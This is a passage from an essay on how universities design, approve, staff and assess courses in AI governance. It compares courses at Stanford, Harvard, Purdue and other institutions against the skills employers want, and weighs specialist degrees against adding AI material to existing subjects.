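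Most of these courses enroll few students. A Columbia University course on AI policy (2026) had filled all 25 places by mid-August. Brown University's *So you think you want to govern AI?* (2026), a computer science seminar, has 15 seats. A full class suggests that students are interested, but seminars are small by design and often fill up.

### From proposal to classroom

AI governance spans several departments, and this causes practical problems. Stanford lists its course under law, computer science, communication and political science. The law school has its own grading system, so law students take the policy memo pass/fail and are graded on a research paper of at least 25 pages. They can also skip the last two lectures, which clash with the law school's reading period.

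Larger programmes take longer to approve. Muzny and colleagues estimate that a new AI degree takes one to two years because the proposal has to pass through several committees. They suggest this is why concentrations (specialisms within an existing degree) were the most common kind of AI programme they found, at 118 of 361. A single course is quicker still. Florida Atlantic University's *AI in State and Local Government Administration* (2025) seems to have gone for approval in March 2025 and was scheduled for that autumn.

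Some teachers begin even more cautiously. CU Denver School of Public Affairs' *New Special Course Explores What It Means to Be an AI‑Ready Public* announces a summer course under the heading "Special Topics", a label American universities often use to try out a course before adding it to the catalogue permanently.

Small colleges can offer an AI governance course they couldn't staff themselves by sharing one from outside, although students may have nobody on campus to ask about it. Reinhardt University (2026), Nebraska Wesleyan University and Goldey-Beacom College (2026) each have a course called *AI Governance and Ethics*, with almost identical descriptions. Reinhardt's description refers readers to Rize, an outside provider, and lists no faculty member for the course.

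Teachers of an AI governance course need a common starting point. In *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025), Weuts, Bleher and five colleagues at universities in Belgium, Germany, Poland, Hungary, China and the Philippines designed a semester course for students from different disciplines. Part of the course covers five sources of failure: bad data, badly specified goals, poor performance in new situations, misuse by people, and weak oversight. Each discipline can help examine these failures. If a hiring program rejects too many women, a computer scientist can look for the cause in the data, a lawyer can ask whether the employer has broken the law, and a sociologist can study how managers use the program's scores.

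Readings go out of date within months. Stanford's syllabus is dated 19 September 2025, when California's SB 53 was still a bill. Governor Newsom signed it ten days later, about two weeks before the lecture on American law. The reading list also pairs a guide to an American rule on AI exports with the announcement that the government had withdrawn the rule. For a lecture on 1 December, the teachers added a newspaper article from 12 November. They could change readings until two weeks before each lecture. This gives students time to prepare, but someone has to follow the news all term.

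Teachers can spend less time revising a course if they build part of it on material that lasts. Harvard Kennedy School's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (2026) combines established works of philosophy with recent research. Stanford's lecture on how governments handled nuclear power and biotechnology will also need little revision, whereas a summary of the latest American policy may be out of date by the following year.

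The form of assessment determines how much practice students get. A policy memo is easy to set and resembles what think tanks produce. At Harvard Law School, students can choose to write a long paper and get comments from a teacher and classmates on a nearly complete draft. In a simulation, students practice compromising with opponents by playing regulators, companies and campaigners who have to agree on, for example, a deadline for reporting incidents. A legal clinic gives more realistic practice, because students advise real clients under a qualified lawyer, but it needs far more supervision, so only a few students can take part. Florida Atlantic has a lighter version called service learning, in which some of the coursework serves the community.

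New teachers can borrow a lot of material. Open Forum for AI's *Public-Sector AI Curriculum* offers syllabuses that list the skills they develop, such as policy writing and understanding regulation. It also suggests using a language model to turn a syllabus into full course materials. An openly licensed syllabus in Usdan's *Generative AI* (2025) gives 20% of the grade for a newspaper-style editorial on AI policy, co-written with an AI. Another 35% is for attacking a model to find its weaknesses, building a digital avatar, or making a deepfake of the professor.

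Textbooks are less developed. In the Indian study, over 90% of the 75 syllabuses listed no book or article specifically about AI ethics, and most relied on standard AI textbooks. Mittal and colleagues blame a shortage of good teaching resources and uncertainty about the core of the subject. They point out that computer science departments also neglected accessibility, the design of software for disabled people, until it had its own free textbook and exercises. Stanford's course uses articles, reports and chapters from several books instead of a main textbook.

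Money for new posts and centres comes from several sources. Reich and Persily hold named chairs, which universities usually fund from private gifts. Philanthropists also pay for research centres, as Open Philanthropy did for CSET at Georgetown University. The US National Science Foundation helped fund Muzny and colleagues' survey of AI degrees and Wiese and colleagues' study of job advertisements. Research grants like these end after a few years, so departments can't use them to fund permanent teaching jobs.

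### Comparing the courses with what employers want

Wiese and colleagues observe that universities usually plan a course from what students know when they arrive, and often fail to consider how graduates will use it at work. The table below instead starts with six skills that governance employers look for or that governance research depends on. "Taught" means the skill or subject appears among a course's topics or aims, and "practised" means students use it in an assignment. The marks for Stanford come from a full syllabus that lists every lecture and assignment. Some of the others come from short descriptions, so "not listed" is weaker evidence than "absent" that a course omits a skill.

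| Course | Survey methods | Legal analysis | Elite interviews | Technical understanding | Policy writing | Knowledge of institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, joint course | Absent | Taught | Absent | Practised | Practised | Taught |
| Harvard Kennedy School, public policy | Not listed | Taught | Not listed | Taught | Taught | Taught |
| Florida, law | Not listed | Taught | Not listed | Taught | Not listed | Taught |
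| Purdue, political science (AI in government) | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Practised | Taught |
| Rutgers, public affairs | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Practised | Practised | Practised |
| Oxford, computer science | Not listed | Taught | Not listed | Taught | Not listed | Taught |

Some of these marks are generous. A lecture that surveys the world's AI regulations counts here as teaching legal analysis, but it won't teach anyone to work through a statute's definitions one condition at a time, as a lawyer must. Purdue's "practised" mark for policy writing refers to the analysis that goes into a memo. A class can teach students which agency does what, but people develop political judgement largely by working in government.

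No course lists survey methods or elite interviews. Stanford's comes closest. Its reading list includes research that compares language models' answers with public opinion, and a former director of the American AI Safety Institute spoke to the class, but no assignment has students write a questionnaire or interview anyone.

Political science and sociology departments already teach both methods, which narrows this gap. A doctoral student can learn survey design there and also take an AI governance course, but has to work out how to combine the two without help, such as how to ask about AI agents when many respondents have never used one. A master's student in public policy or law may never take the methods course.

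Teachers could add some practice without spending much. A class of 60 could write policy memos in groups of three, with each group required to interview one official. A state government could probably handle the resulting 20 interviews a year. Groups could also test a short questionnaire on each other before comparing it with a published poll. Students would learn how easily a badly worded question produces a useless answer, though neither exercise would make them survey researchers.

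Weuts and colleagues report that there is little solid evidence comparing different ways to teach AI ethics. A university could collect some by giving students the same task at the start and end of a course, such as deciding whether a company must report an incident. Someone who doesn't know which answers came first would mark them.

### Finding people to teach

Weuts and colleagues list inadequate training of university staff among the main obstacles, along with slow institutions and a lack of money to develop courses. Their evidence is a review of existing research, not a count of unfilled posts, but the courses also suggest that few people can cover the whole subject. Stanford's, for example, had four teachers. If each of them counted it as a full course, the university gave up three other courses to offer this one, which few departments can do.

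Universities can instead hire practitioners, who can explain how an agency makes decisions. A former director of the White House's national AI office teaches Columbia's course, and Var Shankar teaches one of Schiff's courses at Purdue in some semesters. But practitioners often teach part time and may leave for another job in government or industry. Computer scientists who can explain how to test a model are also in demand at AI companies and public testing bodies.

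Another approach is for specialists in different fields to share the work. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* describes a model called Embedded EthiCS, in which philosophers and computing specialists together write short ethics modules for existing technical courses. In a law course, a computer scientist could similarly spend two sessions showing students how a safety test works, and the law professor could teach the rest.

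Academics have little career incentive to advise a regulator or build a course with three other departments. A young professor's chance of tenure, a permanent post, depends mainly on publishing in the journals or conferences of one discipline, and other work takes time away from that. This may be why Allan Dafoe planned to wait for tenure before working on AI. Reich was already a senior professor when he went to work for the government.

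Reuel is one exception, as she helped to lead the work on the EU's code while she was a doctoral candidate. The pressure may also have eased since Dafoe was at Yale, because AI is now a far more respectable subject. But these are individual cases, and measuring the problem would require comparing the promotions of academics who do policy work with those of similar colleagues who don't.

### Specialist degrees or established subjects

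Universities could create degrees in AI governance or add the subject to their existing training in law, social science and computing. Wiese and colleagues raise a similar question, whether to concentrate these skills in specialists or spread them among everyone who works with AI, but do not answer it.

The case for specialist degrees is that universities teach the relevant disciplines separately. Weuts and colleagues cite earlier research that calls this the BAG model, for "Build, Assess, Govern". Engineering students learn to build AI, social science students to assess its effects, and law students to govern it, with little contact between them. Employers say they struggle to find people with both technical and policy knowledge, and one elective is unlikely to produce many. A two-year degree could fill the gaps in the table by requiring survey design, legal analysis, interviewing and a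 technical course.

But a degree takes so long to set up that its designers have to guess what the field will need. Suppose a university proposed a two-year master's in mid-2023 and approved it 18 months later. The first students would have started in autumn 2025 and would graduate in mid-2027. The committee would have designed the degree before the EU adopted the AI Act and California passed SB 53. A good committee would plan for changes like these, but it couldn't know whether there would be jobs for its graduates.

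Fellowships probably already train more people each year than the specialist field adds jobs. If ten universities each produced 30 graduates a year, many of the 300 would have to look for work in ministries or in ordinary companies, which often give governance work to their existing staff. A university that expands quickly to meet a sudden demand also risks having its students graduate after the demand has fallen, as happened to the petroleum engineers who graduated just as the oil price fell.

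A specialist degree also can't replace some professional training. Someone with a master's in AI governance can't give legal advice or represent a client in court without qualifying as a lawyer.

Teaching Public Service recommends that public affairs schools make AI and digital skills part of their core teaching, both through a required course and by adding material to existing courses on policy, law and statistics. For instance, a statistics lecturer could teach weighting with a poll about AI regulation, without needing approval for a new degree. This would reach students who would never choose a specialist course but may one day have to buy an AI system for a city or draft a minister's reply about one.

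The syllabus studies found that when teachers add AI ethics to a technical course, they often give it one session and no assessment. Adding AI to established subjects will probably achieve little unless departments also require students to do graded work on it, such as a memo or a legal problem. Departments would then need teachers who can mark that work.

On present evidence, most universities would do better to strengthen existing degrees than to launch new ones. Most people who govern AI will work as lawyers, officials, managers or engineers, and much of what makes them useful comes from those professions. A concentration within a law or policy degree is a sensible compromise, because a university can set it up sooner than a new degree and close it more easily if demand falls. A few specialist degrees still make sense at universities that already have strong teachers in several departments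 and nearby employers who offer placements.

University courses do not directly produce the experienced people whom employers find hardest to recruit, but they can teach people who already have that experience. A civil servant who has taken several bills through a legislature may need only a term of evening or online classes to learn how AI models work and how companies test them. People like this can take Purdue's online course or Oxford's module for professionals, and expanding such courses may relieve the shortage of senior staff sooner than any new degree for recent graduates.
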